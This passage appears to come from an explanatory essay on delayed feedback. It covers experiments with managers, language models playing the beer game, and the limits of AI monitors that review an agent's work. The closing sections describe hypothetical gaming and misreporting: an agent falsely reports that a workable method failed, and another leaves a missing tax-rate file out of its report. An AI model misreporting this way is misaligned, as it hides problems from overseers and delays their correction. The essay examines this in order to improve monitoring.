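She may see many more failures than that, but she won't learn something new from each one. The 90 failures from the billing agent's first month all come from work done under the same rules, so she can learn a lot from them about those rules but little about any others. She could learn faster by running several agents under different rules at once or by practising on a simulator.

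Sengupta (2015), in *Why relying on experience could actually harm your business*, recommends such simulators for managers. He argues that people learn well from experience when feedback is immediate and complete and similar actions have similar results, as when a child learns to ride a bicycle. Managers rarely have these conditions, and they can carry a wrong lesson from one job to the next. He also suggests blame-free reviews like those doctors hold after an operation goes wrong. An overseer could hold one whenever a late failure surfaces, although neither simulators nor reviews would make the real results arrive sooner.

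### Experienced managers with a familiar problem

Running a software project resembles overseeing a coding agent more than selling beer does. In *The Experience Trap*, Sengupta, Abdel-Hamid and Van Wassenhove (2008) had several hundred experienced project managers run a simulated software project. Alex, a participant they describe as typical, had managed software projects for NASA and then for companies and government agencies.

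Alex started with four engineers and had them concentrate on writing software. Progress was fast at first. When the project turned out to be bigger than expected, he kept the team small, and the overworked engineers made mistakes and began to leave. He tried to hire more people, but finding and training them took time. Meanwhile, errors that early quality checks might have caught were multiplying. The project finished late, over budget and full of defects.

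The managers rated the game's resemblance to their real projects at 4.32 out of 5. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Experience Trap*, based on an interview with two of the researchers, reports that many managers made the same mistakes again after receiving feedback. A common mistake was to add staff without allowing for the time it takes to hire and train them.

These results show that experience doesn't guarantee good decisions. To show that it doesn't help at all, the researchers would need to compare the managers with novices on the same project. Delay wasn't the only difficulty, since the project grew unexpectedly and real managers often start with unrealistic goals.

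An earlier experiment isolated the delays. Sengupta et al. (1999), in *Coping with staffing delays in software project management*, found that people managed a simulated project poorly when new staff took a long time to hire or to become productive, and considerably worse when both were slow. Slow training did more harm than slow hiring. Bosley (1994), in *An Experimental Investigation of Time Delays in Software Project Staffing*, a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the lengths of the delays:

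| Delay | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 12 days | 60 days |
| Becoming productive | 9 days | 80 days |

Training may therefore have done more harm partly because its long delay was longer. The researchers told participants about the delays in written instructions, so ignorance of the delays doesn't explain the poor results. However, they measured total cost and completion time, which include the loss that even a perfect manager would suffer.

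Bosley's study isolated the delay, but its participants were graduate students in information technology management, not working project managers. The other study tested experienced managers but didn't isolate the delay. Together, the studies make it unlikely that professional experience solves the problem, but they don't measure how much it helps. Experience can also do harm, as it did for the managers in Rahmandad and Gary's experiments whose simulated firm didn't work as they expected.

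Colleagues might notice what one manager misses, or they might all rely on the same misleading reports. *Anatomy of a Decision Trap in Complex New Product Development Projects* (Van Oorschot, Akkermans and colleagues, 2013) examines one firm's failed attempt to develop a product and concludes that teams facing delays can see events through several "information filters" that blur what is really happening. The case shows that having colleagues isn't always enough, though a single failure can't show how often teams have this problem.

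### Language models in the beer game

An AI monitor is a model that checks another agent's work for problems. It doesn't get bored and can read far more than a person, but it could still fail to account for delays. Researchers have tested language models for this weakness by having them play the beer game.

Long and colleagues had copies of a model play all four roles for 25 weeks. They repeated the game 30 times with identical demand.

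| Model | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 |

More than 100 students at Georgia Tech had played under the same conditions. Compared with the student teams, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33 percent and Qwen-3 4B by 77 percent without any extra training. These percentages are approximate, because they imply different averages for the students, about 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's costs in its worst run were higher than both averages.

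The models' orders also varied from run to run, with the largest differences usually towards the factory end of the chain. This happened even when customers ordered four cases every week. A small difference in one order changed the stocks and deliveries that later decisions depended on, so the runs diverged further.

Long and colleagues tested whether this was random noise by asking the model for 10 or 100 answers before each order and using the most common one. This didn't make the orders more reliable. They concluded that the model had systematic faults, such as overreacting to shortages and neglecting beer already on order. An AI monitor could have the same problem. If it tends to treat passing tests as proof that code is safe, it will usually make the same mistake however many times it is asked.

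Training on the costs of past decisions worked better. The most successful version scored each order by the costs from that week to the end of the game, so an order could score worse for costs it caused later. The model trained on randomly varying demand and then did well on the standard pattern, which suggests it had learned more than one sequence of orders. When each role had its own model that learned from that role's costs alone, training reduced the variation only slightly and didn't prevent extreme orders.

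This training relied on a simulator that could play out a whole game and show its harmful consequences without the real-world delay. Developers could train a monitor the same way if they had a good simulation of what agents' mistakes lead to.

Earlier models did worse. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B, and all five amplified swings in demand. A model that decides well when its orders have no delayed effects may still decide badly when they do. Gemini amplified the swings most, with orders varying 19 to 29 times as much as demand, yet it was the only one of the five that showed no bias towards average demand in a simpler task where each order affected a single period.

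Giving the models information about their partners reduced the amplification. For Qwen-2.5-72B, one measure of it fell from 13.8 to 4.5. But Long and colleagues found that information about other players' stocks and deliveries often made the swings worse. They used newer models and a different setup, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

Both studies tested models older or smaller than the best of late 2026, which would probably do better. The beer game also tests repeated control, which is more like correcting an agent than spotting a fault in its work.

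### Knowing the rule for accumulation

Models may do better when a question asks directly about stocks and flows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas gave three models the midterm and final exams from a course that 28 students had taken. The course instructor graded the answers.

| Score out of 100 | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek | Class average |
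|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm exam | 78 | 76 | 60 | 67 |
| Final exam | 72 | 76 | 67 | 59 |
| Midterm question on drawing stocks and flows | 80 | 60 | 13 | 91 |

ChatGPT and Gemini beat the class average on both exams, but all three models fell below it on the question about drawing stocks and flows. They lost many points on that question because they described the graph in words instead of drawing it. Most of their descriptions were reasonable, so the low scores are weak evidence that the models reason poorly about stocks and flows.

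The class had also just studied the subject, which makes it a demanding comparison. But there were only two exams, which the researchers note is too few for a meaningful statistical comparison. The results suggest that leading models usually know how accumulation works, but a monitor, like a person, may not apply that knowledge when nobody asks about it.

### What a monitor can't know yet

A monitor with perfect reasoning would immediately calculate that the billing software has 90 latent defects if it were given the error rate and the lag. It would also keep track of every pending correction, but it couldn't inspect invoices that don't exist yet.

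Suppose 100 of the agent's changes look the same in every record available today, but 15 of them will fail next month because of how customers happen to use them. Any monitor has to treat all 100 alike, and the best it can do is give each a 15 percent chance of failing. Blocking them all would stop 85 sound changes, and allowing them all would let 15 failures through.

A better monitor can still find distinctions that a person would miss, for example by reading the customers' contracts or running the software with the date moved forward. In most of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, so an attentive monitor might have caught many of those errors. A better monitor helps most when evidence exists but nobody has looked at it, and least when the harm depends on events that haven't happened.

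The delay also makes it hard to tell how good the monitor is. Suppose it approves all 20 changes the billing agent makes each day. When the first invoices fail on day 31, the overseer can check the monitor's approvals from day 1 against real results, but not yet those from the next 29 days. She could test the monitor sooner by planting known defects, although it might be better at finding those than the agent's own mistakes.

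### Problems that the agent leaves out

Monitors can also miss problems that are already present. If an agent abandons a method that would have worked and reports that the method failed, a monitor that reads only that run may mistake this for an honest but unsuccessful attempt. People who trust the report might then drop a useful method and not discover the mistake for months, if ever. A company could look for such cases by comparing the agent's results on matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose.

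An agent can also finish its work but leave an obstacle out of its report, which can keep the overseer from fixing a problem early. Suppose the billing agent can't open the file of current tax rates on day 1, so it uses last year's rates and reports that the work is finished. If the report mentioned this, the overseer could supply the file that afternoon. Otherwise, she may not learn of the problem until an invoice fails on day 31, when other work may already depend on the old rates.

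The log recorded the failed attempt to open the file on day 1, but the final report omitted it, so the overseer had no reason to look for it and detection took longer. An AI monitor that reads only the final report would also miss the problem, while one that compares the report with the full log could catch it the same day.
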